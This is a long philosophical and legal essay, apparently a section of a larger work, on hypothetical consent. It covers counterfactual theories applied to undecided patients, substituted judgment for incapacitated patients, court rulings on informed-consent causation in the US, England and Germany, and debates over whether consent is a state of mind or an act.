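Such ties can arise for Nora too, even when the conditions under which she is asked are fixed. Suppose her sister asks her on a quiet Tuesday, with a doctor there to explain. If Nora is as undecided as the diner choosing between fish and lamb, she agrees in some of the nearest worlds and refuses in others. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed the best-known theories of "would have" statements, disagree about what follows.

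On Stalnaker's view, such a statement concerns a single nearest world. Nora either agrees or refuses in that world, so either "she would have agreed" or "she would have refused" is true. If several worlds tie for nearest, nothing determines which one counts, so it is indeterminate which statement is true. On Lewis's view, "she would have agreed" is true only if she agrees in all the nearest worlds. If she agrees in some and refuses in others, both statements are false, and we can truly say only that she might have done either. On a third view, the statements are neither true nor false in such cases, and there is only a chance that she would have agreed.

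The difference affects what a forecast means. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a program gives each of 100 women, whom it cannot tell apart, a 70% chance of agreeing. Under the chosen conditions, 50 are settled on yes, 10 are settled on no, and 40 are equally likely to go either way. If somebody asked them all, we would expect 50 + 20 = 70 to agree, so the program is well calibrated. The table gives the status of "she would have agreed" for women whom nobody asked.

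| View | 50 settled on yes | 10 settled on no | 40 undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | True | False | True or false, but indeterminate which |
| Lewis | True | False | False, and "she would have refused" is false too |
| Chance only | 100% chance | 0% chance | 50% chance |

On Stalnaker's view, the forecast is a reasonable estimate of how many of these statements are true. Fifty are definitely true, and about 20 of the remaining 40 are true, although there is no fact about which 20. If Nora is one of the 40, a bet on what she would have said can never pay out, because no fact determines what her answer would have been.

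On Lewis's view, the same forecast is too high, because "she would have agreed" is true of only 50 of the 100 women, and "she would have refused" of only 10. The gap would be much larger if all 100 women were undecided, each with a 70% chance of agreeing. The program could then be perfectly calibrated on the answers people give when asked, yet "she would have agreed" would be false of every woman. The 70% would still accurately describe Nora's chance of agreeing, but it would not be the probability that the statement on her chart is true.

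If there are only chances, 70% is the average chance across the group, and it describes Nora only if she is typical. Learning that she was one of the 50 would raise the figure to 100%, and learning that she was one of the 40 would lower it to 50%. No further information would change that 50%.

Ordinary speech does not clearly support one view. Someone who insists that an untossed coin would have landed heads seems to have an even chance of being right, which fits the first and third views better than Lewis's. But most of us would also refuse to assert either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails, and Lewis explains why. Doctors need not resolve this, because all three views give the same answer for the women who had made up their minds.

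The choice between these views matters if a hospital takes the rule of substituted judgment literally. For an undecided woman, Lewis's view implies that it is not true that she would have chosen treatment, or that she would have refused it. On Stalnaker's view, one of these is true, but nobody could find out which. On the third view, the hospital can know only the chance that she would have decided each way.

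### Letting the purpose choose the conditions

Broström thinks the reason for the rule should also determine how we complete it. If we ask what a patient would have decided, and we ask because we care about her considered judgment, we should imagine her informed, unhurried and free from undue pressure. This rules out Nora as she was in her last, exhausted month. It doesn't settle whether we should imagine her at fifty or after nursing her husband, since she could think clearly at both times but valued different things.

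Broström's own proposal needs less precision. He doubts that following a hypothetical decision extends anyone's self-determination, but suggests that asking what the patient would have decided shows respect for her. The surrogate recognises that the patient has her own point of view, learns what they can about it and interprets it charitably. It would be disrespectful to decide as Nora would have on her worst day, but the surrogate does not have to specify the exact conditions under which Nora would be deciding. Broström holds that if the surrogate sincerely tries and gets it wrong, the mistake alone does no moral harm.

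This approach makes good sense of Nora's case if there was no fact about what she would have decided. It is less convincing if she had a firm view that her sister misread, because then the doctors will have done something to Nora that she opposed, however respectfully her sister behaved. Broström finds the approach more plausible for patients in a persistent vegetative state than for those who are likely to recover and might then object.

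### The life the patient valued

*Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) replaces the hypothetical decision with a fact about the patient's past. It argues that surrogates should choose whatever best promotes the life she valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. What she would have decided is usually good evidence of which choice does that, because people tend to choose in line with their values, but it is only evidence. If she often misjudged probabilities, or favored an option merely because a doctor described it as avoiding harm, her surrogate has no reason to repeat the mistake.

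The reason behind a choice matters too. A surrogate need not repeat a refusal that came from a fear the patient regretted, such as the fear of needles that kept the woman from accepting intravenous drugs. But if she had refused injections because her religion taught that they violate something sacred, her surrogate should refuse them as well.

Values can change, and Phillips and Wendler give priority to the ones the patient held most recently while competent. If Nora came to think, after caring for her husband, that there was no shame in needing help, her remark at fifty no longer counts. They also don't assume that one option must be correct. How someone wants to live rarely determines which of her five favourite restaurants she should go to, and once she is unconscious there is no point in predicting which socks she would have put on. When several options fit the life the patient valued,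 the surrogate may choose any of them.

A patient who needs a ventilator may have valued both her independence and her remaining years but left no indication of how to trade one for the other. The experiments on gambles and framing suggest that this is common. Phillips and Wendler's approach at least lets the surrogate say so, whereas the rule taken literally requires the surrogate to name the decision the patient would have made. Their approach cannot help with Saikewicz or Storar, because it covers only people who were once competent.

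Stout also starts from the patient's values, but he has the surrogate ask what she herself would choose if she cared about what the patient cared about. In his example, a retired philosopher named Phil lived for rational inquiry and his family, then became so anxious in old age that he could hardly make any decision. A stroke leaves him permanently unconscious. His daughter takes on his two lasting values, thinks the matter through in her own way and decides to stop the respirator. She does not have to choose between deciding as the younger Phil would have and deciding as the anxious Phil would have.

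This removes the need to imagine how Phil would have reasoned, but it makes the result depend on who the surrogate is. A cautious daughter and a bold one could agree completely about what Phil valued and still reach opposite decisions. Stout would probably accept this, since he wants patient and surrogate, in a sense, to decide together, but it means the outcome is no longer a prediction of what Phil would have decided.

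### Fitting the story, or living with uncertainty

*Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* describes a similar division among people who write about patients in comas and vegetative states. Some want the reconstructed preference to match one the patient really had, and look for clear, specific and repeated statements. Others reply that these patients are often young and may never have formed a preference about such a condition. They ask which decision fits the patient's character, relationships and life story.

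Coherence uses evidence that a search for explicit statements would miss, such as how a man coped with an earlier injury. But a life story can continue in more than one intelligible way, as the philosopher Jeffrey Blustein admits. He counts this as a strength, because surrogates no longer have to find the one accurate answer. Critics worry that it also gives them more room to write their own wishes into the story. Relatives' accounts also change, as in one study in the review, where most relatives at first wanted life-sustaining treatment but later came to think the patient would not have accepted it. By then they may have understood the patient's condition better, or been worn out.

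The wording of the doctor's question may also affect the answer. The review suggests that relatives look for past statements when asked what the patient would have wanted, and describe her character when asked who she is. It recommends asking both questions over several conversations. If the first question reminds Nora's sister of the remark about washing and the second reminds her of the years of nursing, then constructed answers are a problem for surrogates as well as for patients.

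The philosopher Daniel Brudney also asks how much weight a patient's predicted answer should carry. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses his comparison of two Jehovah's Witnesses, neither of whom would agree to a transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not especially devout and has belonged to several other faiths. The usual rule treats them alike because the predicted answer is the same, but Brudney would give that answer much more weight in the first case. He considers how consistent the patient's values were over time, how well they fitted together, how far the patient had reflected on and affirmed them, and how committed the patient was to them.

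An actual refusal has authority because the patient made it, so doctors would have to respect the convert's refusal if he were awake, however new his faith was. A predicted refusal can draw only on the values behind it, so it is fair to give the convert's less weight when he might have abandoned those values within a year. Brudney's distinction therefore gives developers of predictors a second thing to measure besides the likely answer, which is how deeply that answer is rooted in the patient's values. Two patients could both have a 95% chance of refusing blood and still differ greatly in this respect.

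Brudney also accepts that many bedside decisions involve "irreducible uncertainty", which would remain even if everyone discussed their values beforehand. Moore and colleagues observe that only one of the commentators on his article fully acknowledges this. Many clinicians would like to tell a family that they are doing what the patient would have wanted, and sometimes they can. Nora's sister could truthfully say that Nora had once hated the idea of depending on others, had softened, and had never decided about herself. The doctors might then try the ventilator for a month because she has a reasonable chance of waking and they can stop it later, and they would not need to write on her chart that she would have agreed.

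## Court rulings on what a patient would have agreed to if properly told

Unlike Nora, who could never tell anyone what she would have decided, the patient in a negligence case can usually give evidence about it, but only after she knows how the treatment turned out. In a typical case, a doctor fails to mention a risk, the patient agrees to an operation, and the harm occurs even though the surgeon operates competently. She sues, and the doctor replies that she would have agreed even if he had told her about the risk.

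If a patient would have agreed to the treatment even after a proper warning, the doctor who failed to warn her normally owes her nothing, because his silence made no difference. Under the "but for" test of causation, she must show that she would have escaped the injury if the doctor had not made his mistake. American, English and German courts apply this test in different ways to a decision that the patient never had a proper chance to make.

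### What a prudent patient would have decided

In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with back pain. Spence did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and told Canterbury's mother that the surgery was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning the risk might have deterred patients from surgery they needed.

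In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered a new trial after the trial judge had ended the case before it reached the jury. Judge Robinson, writing for the court, required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. The patient must also prove that disclosure would have led to a refusal. Robinson did not trust patients' own testimony about that, because he wrote that it "hardly represents more than a guess" and that the injury may influence it. He therefore told courts to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, and to treat the patient's testimony as relevant but not let it dominate. The court confirmed in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978) that a patient cannot prove causation merely by stating in hindsight that he would have refused.

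Robinson expected the prudent-person test to make findings more accurate and trials simpler. It may do so for typical patients, just as a simple rule about what most Americans want predicted patients' choices as accurately as their relatives did. But Robinson also held that a patient may decide for any reason that appeals to him. Under the test, a man who would have refused because his brother died under anaesthetic loses his case if a prudent person would have gone ahead. A prudent person also differs from an average one, because many real patients would answer differently depending on how the surgeon worded the risk, and presumably a prudent person would not.

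The test gives an answer even when the patient does not know what he would have done, because the answer does not depend on him.

### The patient who would have gone away to think

Carole Chester, a travel journalist, had suffered from back pain for six years and wanted to avoid surgery. On Friday 18 November 1994 she saw the neurosurgeon Fari Afshar, who recommended removing three discs from her spine. When she asked about the risks, he replied that he hadn't crippled anybody yet. He did not mention a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated on the following Monday, and she woke partly paralysed. She could not prove that he had made any error in the operation.

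Chester testified that if she had known the risk, she would have asked journalist friends whom to see and sought at least two more opinions. She did not claim that she would never have had the operation. The trial judge accepted that she would not have had surgery that Monday, but thought it impossible to say what she would have decided after further advice.

In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled three to two for Chester, the patient. Lord Bingham and Lord Hoffmann dissented because they thought she had to prove that a warning would have led her to avoid or reduce the risk. A later operation would have been just as dangerous, whoever performed it. Hoffmann compared her to someone who learns the odds of a number coming up at roulette, leaves the casino and returns the following week to place the same bet.

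Lord Steyn pointed out that the patient would probably have escaped injury even if she had eventually agreed to the operation. If there was a 50% chance that she would have had it later, her chance of suffering the same damage was between 0.5% and 1%. Even if she was certain to have had it, the chance was at most 2%. So the court didn't need to know what she would have decided to conclude that she would probably have been unharmed.

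This argument is not enough on its own. A secretary who moved the operation from Tuesday to Monday by mistake would also have caused the injury in this sense, since it probably would not have occurred on the Tuesday. Lord Walker, who voted for Chester, warned against comparing an accident that has already happened with the small chance of its happening on another day. But he thought Afshar's silence differed from a coincidence, because the injury was the one Afshar had a duty to warn Chester about.

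Lord Hope conceded that Chester could not win on ordinary principles of causation and decided for her on policy grounds. A patient who would find the decision difficult needs a warning more than one who already knows her answer. If she had to prove that she would never have agreed to the operation, doctors could fail to warn undecided patients without having to compensate them. That requirement could also favor confident witnesses over patients who could not honestly claim that they would have refused.

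Lara Khoury (2005) describes the decision in *Chester v. Afshar* as another departure from the orthodox rules of causation to help a claimant the judges thought deserving. An opinion piece in the *New Law Journal* argues that the decision distorted the law and reports that the Court of Appeal thought it was wrongly decided.

### How English courts have limited the exception

Lower courts must still follow *Chester*, but they have kept it narrow. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held in *Duce* that a patient must at least show that the operation would not have taken place when it did. Guildhall Chambers' *Informed consent who knows whats best* (2026) describes a claim that failed because the judge found that the patient would probably have gone ahead that day even if warned about chronic pain. Judges still use the *Chester* exception, however. According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Extracting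 Informed Consent* (2024), a woman who suffered nerve damage when a dentist removed her tooth won under the ordinary test, and the judge said she would also have won under *Chester*.

English judges ask what the particular patient would have done, but they share Robinson's worry about hindsight. In the High Court case *Julia Tosh v Vivek Gupta* (2025), a woman who developed a rare complication after haemorrhoid surgery said she would have chosen other treatment. The judge adopted a 1994 approach that gives particular weight to what a reasonable patient would have decided, and little weight to a claimant's testimony against that unless something else supports it. Tosh lost, and Clyde & Co, the surgeon's solicitors, report in *The Hindsight Trap* (2025) that the court thought the outcome had influenced her view.

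Hindsight can mislead honest witnesses too. The judgment in Tosh's case quotes an earlier one, *Diamond*, about a woman who said she would have chosen a different repair if her surgeon had told her everything. The trial judge accepted that she sincerely believed this, but not that it was true. Her account of what the surgeon said came from memory, accurate or not, but she had put together her account of what she would have chosen after the event.

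Sometimes the patient cannot conduct the case. In *HQA v Newcastle-upon-Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), a surgeon accidentally cut a 25-year-old woman's aorta during heart surgery, and she suffered a serious brain injury. Her husband sued on her behalf in the High Court. One issue was whether she would have postponed the operation to get a second opinion.

The evidence included a consent form that put the risk of death at about 20%. According to another doctor at the hospital, she had signed it nine days earlier for an operation that the hospital then cancelled. On the day of the surgery she signed another form, which put the risk at 5–10%, and the surgeon says he tore up the first. Her earlier signature suggests that she would have accepted the lower risk, but it doesn't show whether she would have wanted to hear from another surgeon first. *High Court rules in favour of brain-injured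 patient*, by her solicitors, Hay & Kilner, reports that she won the case, which also concerned how the surgeon planned the operation.

### A genuine conflict of decision

Under section 630h(2) of the German Civil Code, a doctor who failed to inform a patient properly can argue that she would have consented anyway. *Aufklaerung Einwilligung neuere Rechtsprechung*, from the Hesse medical association (Landesärztekammer Hessen), explains that the patient can respond by making it plausible that proper information would have left her genuinely torn about whether to consent. If she succeeds, the doctor must prove that she would have agreed.

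The leading recent example concerns a 56-year-old woman who suffered permanent nerve damage after a knee replacement in 2011. Her doctors had used two catheters to numb her leg. An expert thought they could have used painkillers alone, or a single catheter, which would have halved the risk of nerve damage but relieved less pain. She told the appeal court that she wasn't sure how she would have decided if she had known this, and that she thought she would probably have refused only in hindsight. The court dismissed her claim because she had not made it plausible that she would have decided differently.

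The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that decision in *VI ZR 277/19* (2021). It held that patients have to make it plausible that they would have been torn about whether to consent, but not that they would have refused, and that judges should not demand too much detail. The court also criticised the question the appeal judges had asked the patient in this case. They had asked what she would have done if told that two catheters were the surest way to prevent pain and would help her move sooner. This left out the main advantage of the alternatives, a lower risk of nerve damage. Her answer could therefore have been as unreliable as consent given after one-sided advice.

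In *VI ZR 165/23* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof changed the position of patients like Chester. On a Friday in May 2013, a hospital advised a woman with a suspected tumour at the base of her skull to have surgery the following Tuesday. The staff did not explain the risks until Monday evening, which the appeal court considered too late for valid consent. She says the operation left her with lasting nerve pain and a paralysed eye muscle.

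At the appeal hearing, a medical expert explained in detail how he would have held the consent discussion. The woman said that this was completely different from the discussion at the hospital, and that it would have led her to seek a second opinion. She said she would have weighed the two doctors' views if they disagreed, and had the surgery if both recommended it. The expert thought that any responsible neurosurgeon would have recommended surgery, so the appeal court concluded that she would have agreed to it, and it dismissed her claim.

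This came closer to properly asking the original question than anything in the English or American cases. The woman described how she would have reached a decision, and the expert supplied the advice she would probably have received. She did not have to claim that she had always had a preference about the surgery. But she was answering years after the operation, when she already had the injuries she blamed on it, and a real second opinion might have raised doubts that the expert did not.

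The Bundesgerichtshof accepted the finding that she would have agreed to a later operation but held that this did not establish hypothetical consent, because the doctor must show that the patient would have consented to the operation that actually took place. The hospital can still argue that a later operation would have caused the same harm, but it must prove this, which would usually be impossible for a rare complication that occurs at random. The court sent the case back for a new hearing.

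| | *Canterbury* | England after *Chester* | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The patient must prove that a prudent person would have refused | The patient must prove that she would not have had the operation when she did | The doctor must prove that she would have agreed, once she makes a genuine conflict plausible |
| Main evidence | The risks, the alternatives and the patient's circumstances | Her own account, checked against what a reasonable patient would have done | Her explanation of why she would have been torn, and expert evidence about proper advice |
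| If she cannot say what she would have decided | She can win if a prudent person would have refused | She can win if she would have postponed the operation | She can win if the conflict is plausible and the doctor cannot prove that she would have agreed |

### Finding a fact or allocating a loss

Suppose the same undisclosed risk injures 100 patients. If their doctors had warned them, 60 would have had the operation that day, 15 would have refused it for good, and 25 would have postponed it, with nothing yet determining their final decision. The risk would have been just as small later.

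If judges could tell these patients apart, 15 would win under the test that Bingham and Hoffmann preferred, and 40 would win under the majority's approach in *Chester*. The same 40 would normally win in Germany. Under *Canterbury*, all or none of them would win, depending on what a prudent person would have done. The burden of proof matters more when the evidence is poor. In England, some of the 40 would fail to prove their case. Some of the other 60 would win in Germany because their doctors could not prove that these patients would have agreed.

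For the 60 and the 15 patients, courts applying the English and German rules are trying to find a fact about what the patient would have decided. For the other 25, there is a fact about whether they would have postponed, but there may be no fact about what they would finally have decided. Under *Chester*, it is enough for liability that the patient would have postponed, and Lord Hope openly based this on policy. The German rule has a similar effect through the burden of proof. The dissenting judges' test also allocates the loss, by leaving it with the injured patient.

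Bingham's objection to making the doctor pay is serious, because damages could be very large even though nobody has shown that the missing warning made the patient's condition worse. Hoffmann considered a modest payment for violating her right to choose, but thought judges would struggle to set the amount and the lawsuits would cost too much. Such a payment would at least match what all 100 patients lost, the chance to decide with the relevant information.

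### Why a choice is different

Courts often settle uncertain hypotheticals. In HQA's case, the judge also had to consider how many minutes the surgical team would have saved by preparing differently. Civil courts do not need certainty, because they treat whatever is more likely than not as established. Chance also affects physical outcomes, not only decisions. Whether a second operation would have injured Chester was a matter of chance, and the judges still decided her case.

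This is a good answer to anyone who thinks courts should refuse to ask what a patient would have done. If there was a 90% chance that she would have gone ahead, a judge can reasonably decide the claim on that basis, even if nothing had settled her answer. But the judge has then found a probability, and saying "she would have agreed" may go beyond the evidence, as it did for the undecided Nora.

A choice also differs from the missing minutes because it belonged to the patient. Hope wrote that the decision was hers "to take, and for her alone". A judge who finds that she would have agreed is not making that decision for her, since the operation is over and only compensation is at stake. In the tumour case, the appeal court treated the woman's consent as invalid although it ruled in the hospital's favour. A finding that a patient would have consented can therefore protect a doctor from paying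 damages without authorising the surgery.

The doctor's silence may also have stopped the patient from forming a preference. If Chester would have made up her mind by talking to friends and other surgeons, Afshar's failure to warn her prevented those conversations. That is a reason to resolve the uncertainty about what she would have chosen against the doctor rather than the patient. The reason is weaker when the doctor can show that the patient had already weighed the same risk and accepted it, because the court can then rely on that earlier decision.

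## The owner who would have said yes: whether consent is a state of mind or an act

A court can find that a patient would have agreed to an operation and still hold that she never validly consented to it. Similarly, suppose a man takes his neighbour's bicycle from her open shed while she is at work, rides it to the station and returns it by six. He didn't ask her, but she would gladly have agreed if he had. Did he have her consent?

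The owner's consent would release him from his duty to leave her bicycle alone, but philosophers disagree about what she must do to consent. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) describes two main answers. Some philosophers think she need only form a certain state of mind, and others think she must also communicate it, or at least try to.

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives an example in which hypothetical consent clearly isn't binding. On Monday, a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would sell it for $100, but nobody makes an offer. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. On Wednesday a buyer asks a court to make him sell it for $100, because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin thinks the owner was just lucky that nobody made an offer on Monday.

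### Consent as a state of mind

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, holds that people can change one another's rights and duties by exercising their will, without any observable conduct. On her account, the bicycle's owner consents by intending that her neighbour take it, though her consent lacks moral force if it results from something like duress or insanity. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that the owner consents by waiving her objection. A nod or a note is evidence of the waiver but not part of it. Someone who acts without such evidence may be to blame even if the other person has consented.

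The best argument for treating consent as a state of mind is that it gives people control over whether others wrong them. Suppose the owner emails her neighbour to say he can take the bicycle, and the message lands in his spam folder. If consent had to reach him, he would wrong her by taking the bicycle, even though she was willing to let him and had tried to tell him so. This counts against theories that require the message to arrive, but not against those that require only an attempt to send it.

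On this view, a person can consent before anyone asks. Suppose the owner hears that the buses are on strike and decides, before her neighbour asks, that he may take the bicycle if he needs it. He then has her consent without knowing it. In the original example she had decided nothing, so although she would have waived her objection if he had asked, she had not waived it when he opened the shed.

Renzo imagines two devices that help show what a perfect predictor would detect. One reveals what people want. It could show the neighbour that the owner would like him to have the bicycle, but he would still have to wait, because people sometimes decide not to permit what they want. The other lights up when the owner waives her claim, and Renzo thinks the neighbour could then take the bicycle even though she had said nothing. A program that forecasts consent differs from both, because it predicts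 that the light would come on if he asked.

Someone might reply that the owner was already willing, just as a sleeping runner can already run a six-minute mile. If consent is willingness, and willingness can be a disposition, a perfect predictor would detect consent that existed before anyone asked. But Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that challenges this reply. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking, so his disposition to say yes does not make him willing for you to take it unasked. The reply still works for an owner who would not mind either way, but it implies that she is now consenting to countless things she has never thought about.

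Renzo defends part of the mental view using the case that is hardest for it. A father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. Defenders of the mental view say the son had permission, even though he didn't know it and would have taken the money anyway. They say he is to blame only for trying to take it without permission. Renzo agrees that the father consented but finds this explanation incomplete. If the son needed the money to prevent a tragedy, he might not be to blame at all, yet he would still owe his father an apology or an explanation. Renzo therefore calls the father's consent defective.

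### Consent as something people do

David Owens, whose work Renzo summarises, distinguishes choosing from consenting. Choosing lets us control what happens to us, and consenting lets us control whether it wrongs us. The two usually go together, but a woman may offer a friend her car to show affection without caring whether he drives it. Her permission could hardly show affection if she kept it to herself.

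Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, defends his earlier view that consent always requires public behaviour, and requires communication when the stakes are high. He compares consent, which removes a duty, with promising, which creates one. Since a promise has to be communicated, he expects the same of consent. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept his claim about promises but reject the comparison.

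Alexander instead compares consent to abandoning property. Jane leaves a lawn mower in her driveway and privately decides never to reclaim it. If Jim takes it, thinking it is still hers, he has attempted theft but has not stolen anything. Dougherty answers with a woman who leaves her scarf at a party and decides it isn't worth fetching, but later changes her mind and asks for it back. She is surely entitled to it, but she would have no claim if her private decision had ended her ownership. This is a good objection to Alexander's account of abandonment, because abandonment is supposed to be final. It is less damaging to his account of lending, because an owner who privately gives permission could privately withdraw it.

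Renzo objects that both comparisons are circular, because we can't know whether consent resembles promising or abandonment in this respect until we know whether it requires communication. Victor Tadros offers a more direct argument. He thinks that duties work by limiting the options a person may consider, so releasing someone from a duty means trying to change how he reasons, which nobody can do while keeping the release secret. Renzo's counterexample is the father at the camera, who seems to release his son without trying to influence him. *Permissive consent* (2016) also argues that the way consent changes other people's reasons is a serious problem for the mental view, but it rejects the main alternatives too.

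If consent is an act, someone can still consent before being asked. An owner who tells her neighbour in April that he can borrow the bicycle whenever he likes has consented to his taking it in October. When little is at stake, Dougherty does not even require the permission to reach the person it is meant for. In one of his cases, Jane asks Ken to invite Jim to her party, but Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome. Jim comes anyway, and Dougherty's theory allows that Jane had consented. But the owner in the original example had done nothing that expressed permission, so on this view she had not yet consented, even if a perfect predictor could forecast that she would.

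The painting best fits the view that consent is an act, because a sale is an exchange of commitments rather than a simple permission. Even if the owner had thought on Monday that he would take $100, he would not yet have sold the painting to anyone. Philosophers who think consent is purely mental can agree, if they accept that promises require communication.

The hardest case for Dougherty involves two shy people who have sex. Each is willing and rightly believes the other is too, but neither does anything to indicate it. On his view, they lack consent and act impermissibly. Alexander and colleagues had objected, using a similar case, that this would make a man in this situation as culpable as one who knowingly has sex with an unwilling woman. Dougherty replies that whether an act is permissible and how bad it is are separate questions. Stealing a pear and committing murder are both impermissible,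 but murder is far worse. The law could therefore punish sex against someone's will much more severely than sex without communicated agreement, or not make the latter a crime at all.

This answers the objection about culpability, but Dougherty has to concede that the victim's unwillingness, rather than a lack of communication, distinguishes the most serious sexual offences. The reply will not convince anyone who thinks the shy couple did nothing wrong at all.

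### Requiring both

Many philosophers think consent requires both a state of mind and an act that expresses it. The state of mind matters because a man nodding along to music has not agreed to anything, and the act matters because a private decision gives other people nothing to rely on. On this view, the owner can consent before anyone asks only if she has both made up her mind and expressed her decision, so knowing her mind would not be enough to establish consent.

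Insincerity creates the most difficulty for the view that consent is a state of mind. Suppose the owner tells her neighbour he can take the bicycle but has secretly decided that he can't, so that she can complain later. She lacks the right state of mind, so on this view she has not consented. Yet she can hardly complain that he took it. Renzo answers that people who deliberately mislead others about their state of mind forfeit the claim their consent would have waived, so the neighbour acts permissibly without her consent. Honest misunderstandings are harder to explain this way, though Renzo thinks forfeiture covers at least some of them.

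The table shows how the theories classify four versions of the bicycle case. The "act alone" column represents the minority view that the right kind of exchange is enough for consent, whatever the owner is thinking.

| What the owner did | State of mind alone | Act alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thought about it, but would have agreed | No consent, unless a disposition is enough | No consent | No consent |
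| Decided he could take it and told nobody | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Told him he could, but secretly decided he couldn't | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Decided he could and told him | Consent | Consent | Consent |

*The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that we need not choose, because more than one of these things can turn a prohibition into a permission. Dougherty also suggests that customs may settle what counts as consent to the use of property. On a street where everyone borrows from open sheds, the neighbour may need nothing more. But Dougherty doubts that customs determine our rights over our bodies nearly as much, so conclusions about the bicycle may not apply to surgery.

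Renzo's own theory also considers the person who receives consent. In the ideal case, the owner waives his claim and the neighbour responds to signs that he has done so. Renzo tests this with a case from Mollie Gerver. A man is abroad when a hurricane threatens his porch, and his neighbour can save it only by entering his property. She cannot reach him, but she infers that he would let her in. Renzo thinks she may well be right to go in, but that she does not have the owner's consent in the full sense, because she would have drawn the same inference if the owner had decided on a whim to keep her out.

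Renzo holds this view even if such inferences would be more accurate in the long run than looking for signs of what people have decided. He thinks we should respect each person's actual decision rather than maximise how often we match people's decisions. This is a strong objection to treating predictions as consent, because better accuracy does not remove it. A program that has learned from an owner's ten years of generosity will predict another yes even on the day she decides to refuse.

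### Owing no apology

When the neighbour brings the bicycle back, the owner laughs and tells him to take it any time. He has permission from now on, but her good humour does not show that he had permission when he took it that morning. Renzo argues that people cannot consent to what has already happened, because if they could, others could never be sure that they had acted permissibly.

Whether someone had permission does not settle whether they owe an apology. The son had his father's permission, on Renzo's account, and still owed him an apology. The neighbour had no permission but may owe the owner nothing more than thanks. Similarly, few people would expect an apology for gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop, an example Enoch credits to Dougherty. The passenger would presumably have agreed, but no apology may be expected simply because the touch is trivial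 and helpful. In that case, the passenger's hypothetical consent is only a sign that the touch is not wrong.

The difference matters more if something goes wrong. Suppose a thief takes the bicycle from outside the station. If the owner had lent it, she would have accepted some risk of losing it, and the two of them might reasonably share the cost. If the neighbour took it without asking, he exposed her property to a risk she never accepted, and he should buy her another, even if he could prove that she would have said yes.

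### Dworkin's denial

Dworkin was criticising an argument by the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin accepted for the sake of argument that they would choose Rawls's principles. But he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and denied that it gives anyone a reason to apply those principles to people who never agreed to them.

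Dworkin illustrates this with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, the players discover that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The first player says that the second would have agreed to a rule for abandoning such hands if someone had proposed it before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that the rule is fair. If the second player can show that the rule is unfair, he doesn't also have to rebut the claim that he would have agreed to it.

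In another version, the second player would have agreed only because he badly wanted to play and the first insisted. If he had agreed, he would have been bound. But he didn't, and the fact that he would have agreed does not even suggest that the rule is fair. The same applies to a patient who would agree to treatment only if a doctor pressed her. A program might correctly predict that she would agree, but the prediction would give the doctor no reason to treat her.

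Dworkin allows one exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would consent to a transfusion. If he would have, but later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, the doctor can reply that the man's will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which he needed it. In the painting case, the buyer uses what the owner would have agreed to on Monday to override the owner's refusal on Wednesday.

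By that test, the neighbour is in a better position than the buyer, because the bicycle's owner would have agreed when the neighbour took it. But passing the test cannot be enough. If the buyer had slipped into the house on Monday, left $100 on the table and taken the painting, the owner could rightly have demanded it back on Tuesday, even though he would have accepted that price on Monday. Unlike the doctor treating the bleeding man, the buyer could have asked first. The owner would also have agreed without knowing what he was selling.

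### What Enoch rescues

Enoch thinks Dworkin is right about some cases and wrong about others. He starts with two objections to hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. The second is that hypothetical consent seems redundant. If a transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live, then her wish to live already explains why it is permissible.

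He answers the second objection with an analogy from chemistry. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. Knowing that the substance dissolves may be enough to explain what it does in a living body, whichever structure makes it soluble. Similarly, a patient might have accepted blood because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, and only because she would have agreed, her hypothetical consent helps explain why it is permissible.

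To answer the first objection, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He finds two concerns, both connected with autonomy. Nonalienation is the concern that a person's life should not go against her deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that certain decisions should be hers. In his example, Enoch asks for the salt at dinner, and his daughter refuses to pass it because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but her refusal still goes against his sovereignty, because it is his food and his body. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation by showing that a treatment fits what someone cares about, but it cannot serve sovereignty, because the person has not decided anything.

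Like Phillips and Wendler, Enoch treats a refusal that comes from a fear of needles differently from one that comes from religious belief. He thinks doctors may give an unconscious patient a transfusion if he would have refused only out of fear, but finds it at least more troubling if the patient is a Christian Scientist. The answer that counts is therefore the one a person would give in conditions that bring out her deep commitments, which may differ from the one she would give if she simply woke up.

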